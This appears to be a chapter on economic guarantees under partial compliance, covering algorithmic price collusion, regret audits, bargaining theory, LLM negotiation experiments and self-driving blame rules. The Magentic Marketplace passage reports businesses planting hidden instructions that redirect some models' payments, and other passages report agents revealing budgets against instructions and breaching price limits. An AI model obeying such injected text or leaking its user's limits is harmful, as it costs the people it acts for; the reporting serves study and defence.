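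Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if the optimiser earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, the average price stays above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however fine the price grid. Both sellers also earn a fixed fraction of the monopoly profit.

Suppose the optimiser draws each price uniformly at random from 0 to 1 dollar. A learner that charges *p* makes the sale with probability 1 − *p*, so it earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest at 50 cents. Its regret can vanish only if it charges about 50 cents nearly all the time, which earns it 25 cents per round. The optimiser makes the other half of the sales at an average price of 25 cents, so it earns 12.5 cents per round. Buyers pay 37.5 cents on average.

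The optimiser can do better with a different fixed distribution, in which it charges more than *p* with probability *c*/*p* for every price *p* between *c* and 1. The learner then earns *c* whichever of these prices it charges. Slightly raising the probability of 99 cents makes 98 cents the learner's best price. The learner then sells with probability about *c*, and the optimiser makes the remaining sales and earns about *c* ln(1/*c*) per round. The optimiser's earnings are largest when *c* = 1/*e*, where each seller earns about 37 cents and buyers pay about 74 cents.

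The optimiser draws its prices from the same distribution in every round, whatever the learner has done, so they can't serve as a threat. The learner charges a high price because that is its most profitable reply. If its algorithm also has vanishing swap regret, the two policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium, so neither seller can gain much by switching policies.

Because its constants are small, the proof guarantees the optimiser only about 1 cent per round, which is no more than a competitive seller might earn on a one-cent grid. The 74-cent figure comes from numerical calculations for grids of up to 200 prices, and these calculations agree with the continuous approximation above. The theorem also holds when buyers respond less sharply to price differences, provided they remain sensitive enough.

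This outcome may not count as collusion. Courts in the United States generally require an express agreement to hold sellers liable for price fixing, and here there is none. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) treats collusion as one kind of pricing above the competitive level, in which several firms' conduct jointly sustains the higher prices.

### Auditing one seller at a time

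Hartline, Long and Zhang propose that regulators test each seller's swap regret. A seller meets their standard if its pricing is close to a best response to the market it faces, and any seller can do this regardless of what its rivals do. The auditor can run the test without the source code, using a record of the prices the seller charged, the quantities it sold and the probabilities with which its algorithm chose each price. With high probability, the test passes a seller whose regret is at most a target *r* and fails one whose regret exceeds 2*r*.

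The sample size the test needs grows with the square of $k\bar p/(\alpha r)$, where $\bar p$ is the highest price and $\alpha$ is the lowest probability with which the seller tries any price. With 10 prices up to 1 dollar, $\alpha$ = 0.01 and a target regret of 5 cents, that square is 400 million, which is then multiplied by a constant and a logarithmic factor to give the number of rounds. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop the requirement that a seller try every price. For prices the seller never tried, their auditor assumes the demand that would make its regret highest, so the seller has to supply evidence that it is competitive. They still expect the method to suit mainly online markets with very frequent sales.

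Passing the audit doesn't show that a seller's prices are low. In the example with the 74-cent average price, a learner with vanishing swap regret passes while charging 98 cents. The optimiser fails because its regret is about 60 cents a round. It earned only about 37 cents a round, but could have earned 97 by charging 97 against a rival that charges 98. Hartline, Wang and Zhang reply on these grounds that their audit would catch the manipulating seller, and that two sellers cannot both have vanishing swap regret while keeping prices high.

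Their reply is correct if the regulator audits both sellers. If the optimiser is outside the regulator's reach, the learner keeps its clean record and still earns 37 cents per round, while buyers still pay 74 cents.

Even an audit of everyone can miss high prices if the regulator doesn't know the sellers' costs. Hartline, Long and Zhang describe a market where two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Their competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, and their collusive prices are about 0.60 and 0.66. Sellers with costs of about 0.26 and 0.38 would choose those collusive prices without colluding, so a regulator who knows only that costs lie between 0 and 0.4 would have to pass both colluding sellers. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same weakness in simulations of Q-learning, a common trial-and-error algorithm, and recommend investigating which costs are reasonable in the market.

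### How many sellers must comply

Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, work out which combinations of sellers are enough to bring prices down. Their model is also a market where the cheapest seller takes every sale, but it allows demand to fall as the price rises. These results apply when all sellers have the same cost:

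| Sellers in the market | Standard they meet | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two | Both have vanishing ordinary regret | Can stay high |
| Two | One has vanishing swap regret, the other only ordinary regret | Can stay high |
| Two | Both have vanishing swap regret | Falls to about cost |
| Three or more | At least two have vanishing swap regret | Falls to about cost |

Minimizing swap regret pushes prices down because a seller that charges the highest price in use can make a sale only when its rival charges the same. It would have earned more by replacing that price with a slightly lower one. Once both sellers have dropped the highest price, the same reasoning applies to the next highest price.

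Two compliant sellers are therefore enough to keep prices low, though in a market with only two sellers, both must comply. This is a threshold guarantee for buyers, so a regulator of a large market does not need to audit every seller, as long as it is sure that two of them comply.

A weaker audit that tests only for ordinary regret would pass both sellers in the second row of the table, even while they charge high prices. In that row, "can stay high" means that some pair of algorithms that pass this test keeps prices up, not that every pair does. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive if both sellers use mean-based algorithms, which rarely pick a price that has done clearly worse on average. This common family includes exponential weights. Their bound on how long this takes grows like $k^{3k}$, where $k$ is the number of prices. For 100 prices that is 10⁶⁰⁰ rounds,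 so the theorem does not guarantee competitive prices on a human timescale.

Ordinary no-regret guarantees do help keep prices down when more sellers meet them. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) assumes that *M* sellers use no-regret strategies and places no restriction on the other sellers' strategies. If the good costs the sellers nothing and the monopoly price is 1 dollar, the average price is at most about $M/e^{M-1}$ dollars.

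| No-regret sellers | Highest average price |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 74 cents |
| 3 | 41 cents |
| 5 | 9 cents |
| 10 | 0.1 cents |

Collina and colleagues also study what happens when a single seller leaves a group of AI pricing agents that keeps prices high. If the group is in equilibrium and the seller who switches to a no-regret strategy earns no more than the median profit, the price falls to at most (ln *N* + 1)/*N* in a market of *N* sellers, or about 33 cents for 10 sellers and 6 cents for 100. But if the other agents can change their strategies depending on who has left, the price can stay high however many sellers there are.

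### Bids that look competitive one at a time

Some collusion cannot be detected from any single party's record. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid. Suppose two bidders each submit bids spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bid independently, the winning bid averages 2/3. If they always match each other's bids, it averages 1/2, and the seller loses a quarter of the revenue. Yet each bidder's own bids have the same distribution in both cases.

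Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, study colluding bidders whose individual bids have the same distribution as honest bids. They prove that a test that uses only one bidder's history flags these colluders exactly as often as it flags honest bidders, however much data it has. The colluders don't need to communicate, because they can produce matching bids by applying a shared secret key to public information about each auction. They also argue that a regret audit would miss the collusion, because honest bidders with equally noisy bids have at least as much regret, but they leave the general case as a conjecture.

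Agents built on the same language model may match their bids without planning to. Xu and colleagues ran simulated auctions with 20 models from 19 developers, giving each model three different prompts. After they removed the effect of public information, the bids of two agents on the same model had a correlation of 0.053, compared with 0.0001 for agents on different models. The effect is real but far too weak to stand out in the market they studied.

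Bidders in that market, which auctions the right to assemble blocks on the Ethereum blockchain, are often strongly correlated in pairs for ordinary reasons. A test that compares pairs and wrongly flags only 5% of them would have to ignore every correlation below about 0.5, and in some versions below 0.8. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators count independent decision-makers instead of looking for conspiracies. When they traced 40 bidding identities to 23 operators, a standard index of market concentration more than tripled.

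### Measuring the damage to everybody

Two measures describe how much a group loses when some members do not act in their own interest. Both build on the price of anarchy, which compares the total cost when everyone acts selfishly with the lowest total cost they could achieve by cooperating.

*When Selfish Meets Evil*, by Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, defines the price of malice as the total cost to selfish players when some players are malicious, divided by the total cost when everyone is selfish. Both costs are measured at the worst equilibrium. In the paper's example, the owner of each computer in a network either pays 1 for antivirus software or risks losing *L* if a virus reaches the computer. The virus starts at a random computer and spreads through unprotected neighbours. Malicious owners claim to have the software but don't.

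In a simplified version, 100 computers form a ring, protection costs 1 and the loss is 10. An unprotected computer in a group of *m* adjacent unprotected ones has an expected loss of *m*/10. In one equilibrium, every tenth computer is protected, leaving groups of nine unprotected computers, and the total cost is 91. If one of the ten supposedly protected owners is lying, two groups join into one of 19, and the 99 honest owners have a total cost of 108, about 19% more than the original total for all 100.

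Malice can also reduce the cost. If the owners know that one of them is lying and each prepares for the worst case, there is an equilibrium in which every fifth computer claims protection. The honest owners' total cost is then 55, even with the liar present. Selfish owners buy too little protection because they ignore the benefit to their neighbours, and fear partly corrects this, an effect Moscibroda and colleagues call the fear factor. A high price of malice is hard to reduce by other means because fines and rewards don't influence players who want to do harm.

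In 2008 Avrim Blum and colleagues proposed the price of total anarchy, which assumes only that selfish players have vanishing regret, not that they reach an equilibrium. In several kinds of game, the resulting bounds hold even when other players behave arbitrarily. In one such game, *k* sellers each choose where to stand along a street, and every customer goes to the nearest seller. A no-regret seller attracts on average at least 1/(2*k* − 2) of the customers, whatever the others do. With 10 sellers that is 1/18, compared with an equal share of 1/10, so the price of total anarchy is at most 1.8.

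The proof starts with the 2(*k* − 1) places the rivals occupied on any two days. If the seller tried each place against the rivals from the other of the two days, the place nearest to each customer would win that customer, so the trials together would win every customer on the street at least once. The trials would therefore win an average of at least 1/(2*k* − 2) of the customers, and the best fixed place does at least as well over the whole record.

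In this game the group's goal is for no seller's share to be too small, so a guarantee to each compliant seller is also a guarantee about the goal. In the pricing game, the same kind of guarantee gives the learner 37 cents per round at the buyers' expense.

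## Negotiation with parties who may not keep the rules

A negotiation ends in a deal only if both sides agree, so an agent can always refuse. If it must never sell below 40, it can guarantee that against any counterpart by refusing every lower offer. It can't guarantee a gain, because the counterpart can refuse too.

### Enforcing a hard limit

Nobody can prove that a language model will turn down every bad offer, so engineers can enforce a price limit in a separate program at the point where a deal becomes binding, such as the code that signs contracts or releases payments. If the minimum price is 40, the program blocks any sale below 40, whatever the model has agreed to. It works like the monitor in a simplex architecture for cars, but its fallback is easier because the agent only has to walk away. The proof covers a few lines of code, not the model, so this one-sided guarantee holds even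 if a counterpart has completely fooled the model.

A limit that exists only in the model's instructions is weaker. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had pairs of AI agents haggle over 50 real products, including cars, homes and electronics. They gave buyers budgets from 20% below the seller's cost to 20% above the retail price, and told each agent to reject any deal that broke its own limit. These are the breach rates for six of the nine models:

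| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

Newer models break such limits less often. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents over a supply contract. Each unit cost the seller 30 to make and the buyer could resell it for 60, but only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. In the main experiment, each of nine models negotiated with a copy of itself, and both sides were told to refuse any contract that would lose them money. One side accepted such a contract in 19.2% of negotiations for the weakest models, 0.6% for mid-tier models, and none for the flagships GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

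Liang and Xu conclude that instructions are enough of a safeguard for the stronger models. But the flagships had no breaches in only 720 negotiations, which is compatible with a true breach rate of up to about 0.4%. When flagships from different companies negotiated with each other, they signed three loss-making contracts in 1,440, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. At that rate, a firm that signs 100,000 contracts a year would sign about 200 at a loss. A separate check would block these contracts and needs almost no resources.

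The check must still use the right price and the right limit. Four contracts in the study gave the unit price instead of the total, so a program that compared that number with a limit on the total would have misjudged them. The limit may also depend on a forecast. Suppose a shop orders 40 units to resell at 60 each, and demand is normally distributed with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. Selling every unit would bring in 2,400, but on average the shop will sell only about 36 units and take in about 2,160. A limit of 2,400 would therefore allow a contract at 2,300 that loses about 140 on average. Most of the loss-making contracts in the study came from buyers who overestimated their revenue in some way.

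A limit on each purchase doesn't limit the total. An agent that may spend up to 100 at a time can spend 1,000 in ten purchases, so the program also needs to keep a running total and cap it.

### What a counterpart can do within the limit

A buyer's agent with a limit of 60 obeys it by paying 59.99, and a seller who knows the limit can demand exactly that price. Like a car that always yields, the agent can lose nearly everything to the other side without breaking a rule. Zhu and colleagues saw this happen when some sellers asked about the budget early on. Many buyers revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and several models then paid more than the retail price. Even when sellers did not ask, buyers with large budgets bargained less. The average discount differed by almost nine percentage points between the budget levels with the highest and lowest discounts.

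It therefore helps to keep the real limit in the separate program and give the model a lower target. But if the agent accepts every offer the program allows, a seller can find the limit by starting high and lowering the price until a deal goes through. To get a better price, the agent must sometimes refuse a deal that would benefit it, and no proof can establish how often refusing will lead to a better price.

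Stalling can also harm an agent that never breaks its limit. Some of the weaker buyers in the same experiments kept asking for discounts after the seller had named a final price, until the 30-round maximum ended the talks. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, agents took 2.98 rounds on average, while the theoretical optimum was 1.25. Under the terms in their prompts, a deal lost between 10% and 60% of its value to each side with every extra round, so the agents gave up about a third of the possible gain. Real rounds between machines may take seconds, so the actual loss could be far smaller. A separate program can limit the delay by enforcing a deadline as easily as it enforces a price, but a counterpart who knows the deadline can hold out until the last round.

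A price limit also gives no protection against lies about quality, such as the forged painting in the auction example.

### Splitting the difference

Two parties could try to secure a fair share by agreeing to report their limits and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's limit is at least as high as the seller's. If the seller's true limit is 40 and the buyer's is 60, truthful reports give a price of 50, and each gains 10. If the buyer instead reports 42, the price is 41, so the buyer gains 19 and the seller, who reported truthfully, gains 1. The seller's hard limit still holds, but the equal split is an all-comply guarantee, so it can fail when one party misreports.

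If a buyer who doesn't know the seller's limit reports 42 and the limit is 45, there is no deal. Lying still gives him a higher average gain than honesty. Suppose the seller is honest and her limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A buyer who values the object at 60 gains 9 on average by telling the truth and 12 by reporting 40, which is his best report. Under these assumptions, a buyer's best report is always two thirds of his true value. If all buyers report this way and their values are also spread evenly from 0 to 100, an honest seller with a limit of 40 gains 2.7 on average, compared with 9 when buyers are honest.

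Sellers can misreport too. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) describes an equilibrium for this case, found earlier by Chatterjee and Samuelson, in which each side's report is the best reply to the other's. The seller reports two thirds of her true limit plus 25, and the buyer reports two thirds of his plus 8.3. If their true limits are 40 and 60, they report 51.7 and 48.3, so they make no deal and lose a possible gain of 20. In this equilibrium, they trade only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 25.

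### Why no bargaining rule removes the problem

The trouble isn't specific to splitting the difference. Myerson and Satterthwaite consider one seller with one object and one buyer. Each knows their own value for the object but not the other's. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no bargaining rule can then have all four of these properties:

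- **Honesty pays:** each side does best on average by reporting its true value if the other does (Bayesian incentive compatibility).
- **Trade is voluntary:** nobody who knows their own value expects to lose by taking part.
- **Trade is efficient:** the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- **There is no subsidy:** the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

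The argument is easiest to follow when both values are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

1. It is enough to consider rules under which both sides report honestly. If people lie under some other rule, a designer can replace it with one that collects honest reports and then makes each person's best lie for them. The outcome is the same.
2. A buyer with a value of 61 could pretend to have a value of 60. To make honesty pay, the rule must let his expected gain grow with his value, at a rate equal to his chance of getting the object. If trade is efficient, a buyer with value *v* gets the object with probability *v*/100.
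3. A buyer with a value of 0 must not expect a loss. Adding up the growth from there, a buyer with value *v* must expect a gain of at least *v*²/200. This is 18 for a value of 60 and 16.7 on average over all buyers.
4. The same reasoning gives sellers at least 16.7 on average, so the two sides together must receive at least 33.3.
5. Efficient trade creates an average gain of only 16.7. The other 16.7 would have to come from outside.

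A designer can get out of this only by giving up one of the four properties. With values spread in the same way, these are some of the options:

| Property given up | Rule | Price of giving it up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No subsidy | Buyer pays the seller's limit, and seller receives the buyer's | An outsider pays 16.7 per meeting on average |
| Efficiency | Fixed price of 50, which each side accepts or refuses | 25% of the possible gain |
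| Efficiency | Split the difference, with both sides misreporting as above | 16% of the possible gain |
| Voluntary trade | Compulsory participation | Some people expect to lose |

No voluntary, unsubsidised rule reduces the loss below 16% in this case. But the fixed price helps an agent that doesn't trust its counterpart, because accepting any price that beats its own limit is its best choice whatever the other side does, and neither side reports a number it could lie about. The remaining difficulty is choosing the price without knowing either side's limit.

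For other distributions of values, the loss can be larger. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, prove that the best possible rule always captures at least half of the ideal gain, and that no higher fraction can be guaranteed. Gresik and Satterthwaite, in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, show that the loss under the best rule shrinks as the number of traders grows. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes McAfee's rule for such markets, which makes honest reporting each trader's best strategy, needs no subsidy, and loses at most one trade, the one with the smallest gain.

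The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient agreement is also possible if the parties are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. The theorem doesn't apply to Liang and Xu's contracts either, because both sides knew the cost of production and that trade was worthwhile. The agents captured 95.4% of the possible gain and lost the other 4.6% through their own bargaining.

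Better certification of agents wouldn't stop buyers from misstating their limits. Software attestation could show that a buyer's agent accurately reports the limit in its instructions, but the buyer can write a false limit there.

### Negotiations in which lying does not pay

Some negotiations are structured so that honesty is the best strategy. Rosenschein and Zlotkin studied them in the 1990s, and their book *Rules of Encounter* describes much of the work. In a related paper, *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) object that social laws may not be stable, because an agent may do better by breaking a law that everybody else obeys. They look for rules that each agent has its own reasons to keep.

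In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's task-oriented domains, each agent has a set of tasks and may save effort by sharing them. In an all-or-nothing deal, a weighted lottery picks one agent to do everybody's tasks. Whether an agent can gain by lying about its tasks depends on the costs. In a concave domain, adding a task to a set never raises the cost by more than adding it to a subset would. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that agents in a concave domain cannot gain by lying about their tasks when they make all-or-nothing deals.

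A domain is subadditive if doing two sets of tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately. Decoy lies, in which an agent invents a task that it could produce if challenged, often benefit the liar in such domains. Suppose three roads, each 5 km long, lead from a depot to a village. Courier A has a parcel for the village, and courier B has parcels for two farms, 1 km along the second and third roads. Separately, A would drive 10 km and B 4 km, but one van can deliver everything in 10 km by going out on the second road and back on the third. A lottery that picks A to make this trip with probability 0.8 splits the 4 km saving equally, so A expects to drive 8 km and B 2 km.

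Now A invents a parcel for a house 1 km along the first road. A's own trip would still take 10 km, but the joint trip appears to take 12 km. The apparent saving falls to 2 km, and the lottery picks A with probability 0.75. A knows the parcel is fake and drives only 10 km if picked, so it now expects to drive 7.5 km. B expects to drive 3 km. The domain isn't concave, because the invented parcel adds nothing to A's trip but adds 2 km to the joint one.

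*Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* extends the analysis to more than two agents and divides savings by the Shapley value, which reflects each agent's average contribution. In subadditive domains, an agent never gains by hiding a task, and it doesn't gain by claiming a task that doesn't exist if the penalty for discovery is severe enough. It can still gain by using decoy tasks. In concave domains, an agent doesn't gain from any of the three lies.

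These results make truthful reporting stable, but the agent the lottery picks must still do the work, so the parties need a way to enforce the deal. They must also agree on what each task costs, because an agent that can misstate its costs has the same opportunity to gain by lying as the buyer who reports 42.

### Stronger and weaker agents

If nobody can guarantee a share of the gain, the split depends on skill. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, three weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did when buying from a DeepSeek-R1 seller, and received 7% to 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 did when selling to a DeepSeek-R1 buyer.

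Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect with real belongings. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave 69 employees \$100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for them without consulting them again. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000. In two of the runs, each person was randomly given either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

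For the same item, Opus got \$2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid \$2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was \$12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for \$65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for \$38. Yet participants rated Opus and Haiku deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is the midpoint. People with a weaker agent may therefore have no reason to complain or switch. The sample was small. Participants were also trading with colleagues at one company, so a market of strangers might produce larger gaps.

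Capability doesn't fully determine how a negotiation turns out. Liang and Xu found that Qwen3-Max, a flagship model, kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to flagships from other companies. The largest influence on the split was how much each side stood to lose from delay, which the prompt stated as a number for each. Buyers got 71% of the gain when the seller was more impatient and 40% when the buyer was. Both agents knew both numbers in this experiment, but in a real negotiation an agent can't check a counterpart's claim to be in no hurry. In *Project Deal*, by contrast, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for those sellers' higher asking prices.

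### Manipulation by the other side

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, talk to the businesses' agents, and pay. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants certain items and features at the lowest price, and a purchase that lacks any of them is worth nothing.

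In a test of manipulation, businesses could put fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or hidden instructions to the customer's agent into their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted virtually all of this manipulation, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, though strong hidden instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse, and hidden instructions often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business. A spending limit would only cap the loss from each such payment.

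Businesses could also gain an advantage without lying. Every model tended to accept the first proposal it received. The first of three proposals won between 60% and 100% of the time, while the third almost never won in most cases. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a business gains more from a faster reply than from a better offer. The agent's software could remove this reward for speed by withholding all proposals until a set time and then showing them in random order, although the model might still favour whichever proposal it reads first.

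When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. An agent can also follow all its rules and still serve its user badly, as when one in *Project Deal* bought a participant the same snowboard he already owned.

### Duties of care and good faith

The law gives bargaining parties some protection that price limits don't, though a duty of good faith protects them less than one might expect. French law requires parties to negotiate in good faith, but English courts have generally refused to enforce a bare agreement to do so since *Walford v Miles* (1992). American labour law requires employers and unions to meet at reasonable times and confer in good faith, but neither side has to agree to a proposal or make a concession. A party that lies about the goods is usually liable.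 English law also imposes something close to a duty of care, because a party that induces a contract by a false statement may owe damages unless it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement.

Lying about one's limit usually doesn't breach these duties. The professional rules for American lawyers forbid false statements of material fact, but they ordinarily don't treat a client's stated bottom line as a statement of material fact. The buyer who reports 42 breaks the split-the-difference rule but probably doesn't break the law.

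Parts of these duties translate into rules that a program can check:

| Duty | Checkable rule | What the rule misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have reasonable grounds for factual claims | Every claim about the goods must match a record | Wrong records, and misleading omissions |
| Don't stall | Reply within a set time, and never make an offer worse than the last one | Tiny concessions by a party that doesn't want a deal |
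| Keep the user's limit confidential | Block messages that contain it | What the pattern of offers reveals |
| Keep to agreed terms | Compare the final contract with the logged offers | Good reasons for changing the terms |
| Intend to reach a deal | None | The motive itself |

The rule against worse offers resembles the monotonic concession protocol in *Rules of Encounter*. Under that protocol, talks end without a deal if neither side improves its offer in a round. If every improvement must be at least one unit, talks over prices from 0 to 100 end after a limited number of rounds. A counterpart can follow this protocol without ever conceding, and the agent must then make every concession until it accepts the counterpart's offer or reaches its limit.

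Following these rules does not oblige a counterpart's agent to follow them too. The legal duties bind the person or firm that an agent acts for, and Anthropic notes that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf don't exist yet. A marketplace can go further by making the rules a condition of trading. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes expressing negotiation protocols as constraints on the messages that agents exchange, and putting a program between the agents to check and repair those messages. Such a program would apply the same rules to both sides, but it would not constrain a counterpart who negotiates through another channel.

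When a seller's statements are not verified, a duty to be truthful can only deter false claims. Suppose a false claim about quality earns the seller an extra 20 and is discovered one time in ten. The seller profits on average unless the penalty is more than 200 and the seller can be found and made to pay it. Without an enforceable penalty of that size, a buyer's agent should set its maximum price at what the goods would be worth without the unverified claim.

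## Checking a guarantee against blame and actual harm

A penalty for lying deters a seller only if somebody can later show who lied. No-fault guarantees depend on a similar inquiry, because somebody has to decide what caused each crash or loss. Finding the cause doesn't measure how many people were hurt. In the earlier example with the 19.7 m gap, the rear car broke no rule and was not at fault, but it still hit the car in front, so its passengers were not safe.

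To test a guarantee, look for a crash that it rules out. The four kinds of guarantee rule out different crashes:

| Guarantee | A crash that would refute it |
| --- | --- |
| All-comply | One in which every party complied |
| Threshold | One in which at least the stated number, share or set of parties complied |
| One-sided | One that harmed a compliant party, whatever the others did |
| No-fault | One that a compliant party caused |

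A crash refutes the guarantee only if the proof's other assumptions also held. If the car slid on ice that the proof didn't account for, the guarantee didn't apply. It didn't protect the passengers, but the crash doesn't show that it was false.

Testing a no-fault guarantee also requires a definition of "caused" that doesn't come from the rules. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* assigns responsibility to whichever party failed to make the proper response, and concludes that a car following Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) will never cause an accident. Under that definition, no crash could count against the claim. One can test, however, whether the definition agrees with people's judgments of who caused a crash.

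Mobileye tried to show that its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model (RSS) assigns blame as people would in 37 types of situation, which cover 99.4% of US crashes involving light vehicles. The company judged this itself, and the types come from 2004 data, when all the drivers were human. Mobileye also admits that if a car without priority has pulled out and can't stop, only the car with priority may be at fault under RSS, for failing to brake, whereas people would often blame both. It replies that an automated car that people would blame is never cleared under RSS, because such a car does not take the right of way unless others give it. This reply works when the automated car has priority, but when the automated car is the one pulling out, it can be cleared under RSS of blame that, by Mobileye's own account, people would often assign.

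### The case for judging by responsibility

No design can stop other drivers from hitting a boxed-in car, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never helps cause an accident and is cautious enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Counting every crash against such a car would penalise it for things it can't influence.

Clear duties also help to settle who is liable. RSS defines the moment when a situation became dangerous, which Mobileye calls the blame time, and what each car must do from then on. If two cars collide side by side, an investigator finds the moment when the sideways gap became unsafe, allows each car its response time, and checks which one kept moving towards the other. An automated car's sensors record much of the data this requires.

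Supporters also argue that if robotaxis are never at fault, a road used only by robotaxis might have very few crashes. This argument informally restates the RSS theorem about full compliance, and it barely applies to the many years in which robotaxis will share the road with people.

### The case for judging by harm

Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* that a safety record should count every crash, whoever caused it. His example is a hypothetical robotaxi that brakes harder or less predictably than people do, so other drivers keep running into the back of it. None of the crashes are its fault, but it has twice as many as a human driver, and its passengers are twice as likely to be in one. RSS is open to this objection because it lets a front car brake for no reason, at any rate up to the assumed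 limit, and makes the car behind responsible for leaving enough room.

His second argument is that companies are likely to improve what they measure, so a company that reports only at-fault crashes has less reason to work on avoiding crashes caused by other people's mistakes. Machine learning might even produce ways of driving that shift blame to others without reducing harm.

Counting at-fault crashes also requires somebody to assign fault, and the operator holds the data and has a financial interest in the answer. Koopman describes two robotaxis from one company that hit the same towed vehicle on the same trip. The company said the towed vehicle was badly positioned, but later issued a recall to fix the problem. In another case, a robotaxi turned left in front of a speeding car, and a person in each vehicle was hurt. The company put most of the fault on the other driver, although the turn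 was a mistake too. Courts can take years to decide such cases, and a settlement usually leaves the question open.

### How the two sides answer each other

Some of these objections apply to traffic law more than to RSS. *The AV Blame Game* (2022) gives the example of a car that meets a wrong-way driver and, relying on its right of way, stays in its lane until they hit. Pulling over would at least reduce the speed of the impact. RSS wouldn't let the car drive on. When two cars approach head-on, both must brake to a stop, though the one in its proper lane may brake more gently. If both were travelling at 20 m/s and the compliant car has stopped by the time they meet, while the other hasn't slowed, the closing speed is 20 m/s instead of 40. The RSS duty to evade also applies, but only if pulling over would avoid the crash altogether.

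The harm count is less unfair than it looks, because the human figures also include crashes in which a driver was hit by someone else. A blameless car therefore does badly in the comparison only if it gets hit more often than human drivers do.

Koopman would publish both the at-fault and total crash counts. If at-fault crashes fall while the total stays level, the new cars have only shifted blame to other people. But he first wants an independent and transparent way to assign fault, and he says none is in routine use. Until one is, the at-fault count is most useful to developers looking for mistakes they can fix. Only the total count can support a company's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers, because that claim is about total harm.

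### Crashes for which nobody is responsible

Judging by responsibility works only if somebody is responsible. The RSS theorem seems to ensure this, but only in situations that fit its assumptions. In those situations, no crash can happen when every car complies, so every crash must involve a car that didn't. The RSS paper acknowledges that a crash caused by a car swerving late around an obstacle may have no clearly responsible party.

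Naumov (2026), in *Responsible Mechanism Design*, sets traffic rules aside and looks at what each party could have done. He uses two definitions:

- An agent is counterfactually responsible for a harm if it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did.
- An agent is responsible for seeing to it that a harm happens if its action made the harm certain whatever the others did.

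In his examples, two self-driving vehicles approach a junction, and each must choose at the same moment whether to slow down or keep its speed. In the first example, car A is farther from the junction than car B, and they collide only if A keeps its speed and B slows down. Either car alone could have prevented the crash, so both are counterfactually responsible.

In the second case, the vehicles are lorries. They are longer, so they miss each other only if A slows down and B keeps its speed. Neither can ensure that alone. If both slow down, B's choice makes the crash certain, while A's choice leaves a chance of avoiding it. B is therefore responsible for bringing about the crash.

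In the third case, the two cars are equally far away and collide if they make the same choice. Neither car can prevent a crash on its own, and neither choice makes one certain. If they collide, nobody is responsible in either sense. Naumov calls the set of such outcomes the responsibility gap.

If the two agents act in order, one of them can be held responsible for a crash. Suppose A chooses first and tells B by radio. B can then avoid a crash by doing the opposite, so if they still collide, B is responsible. The order also makes the junction safer, because one agent can now prevent a crash. Both benefits depend on the message arriving and on A doing what it announced.

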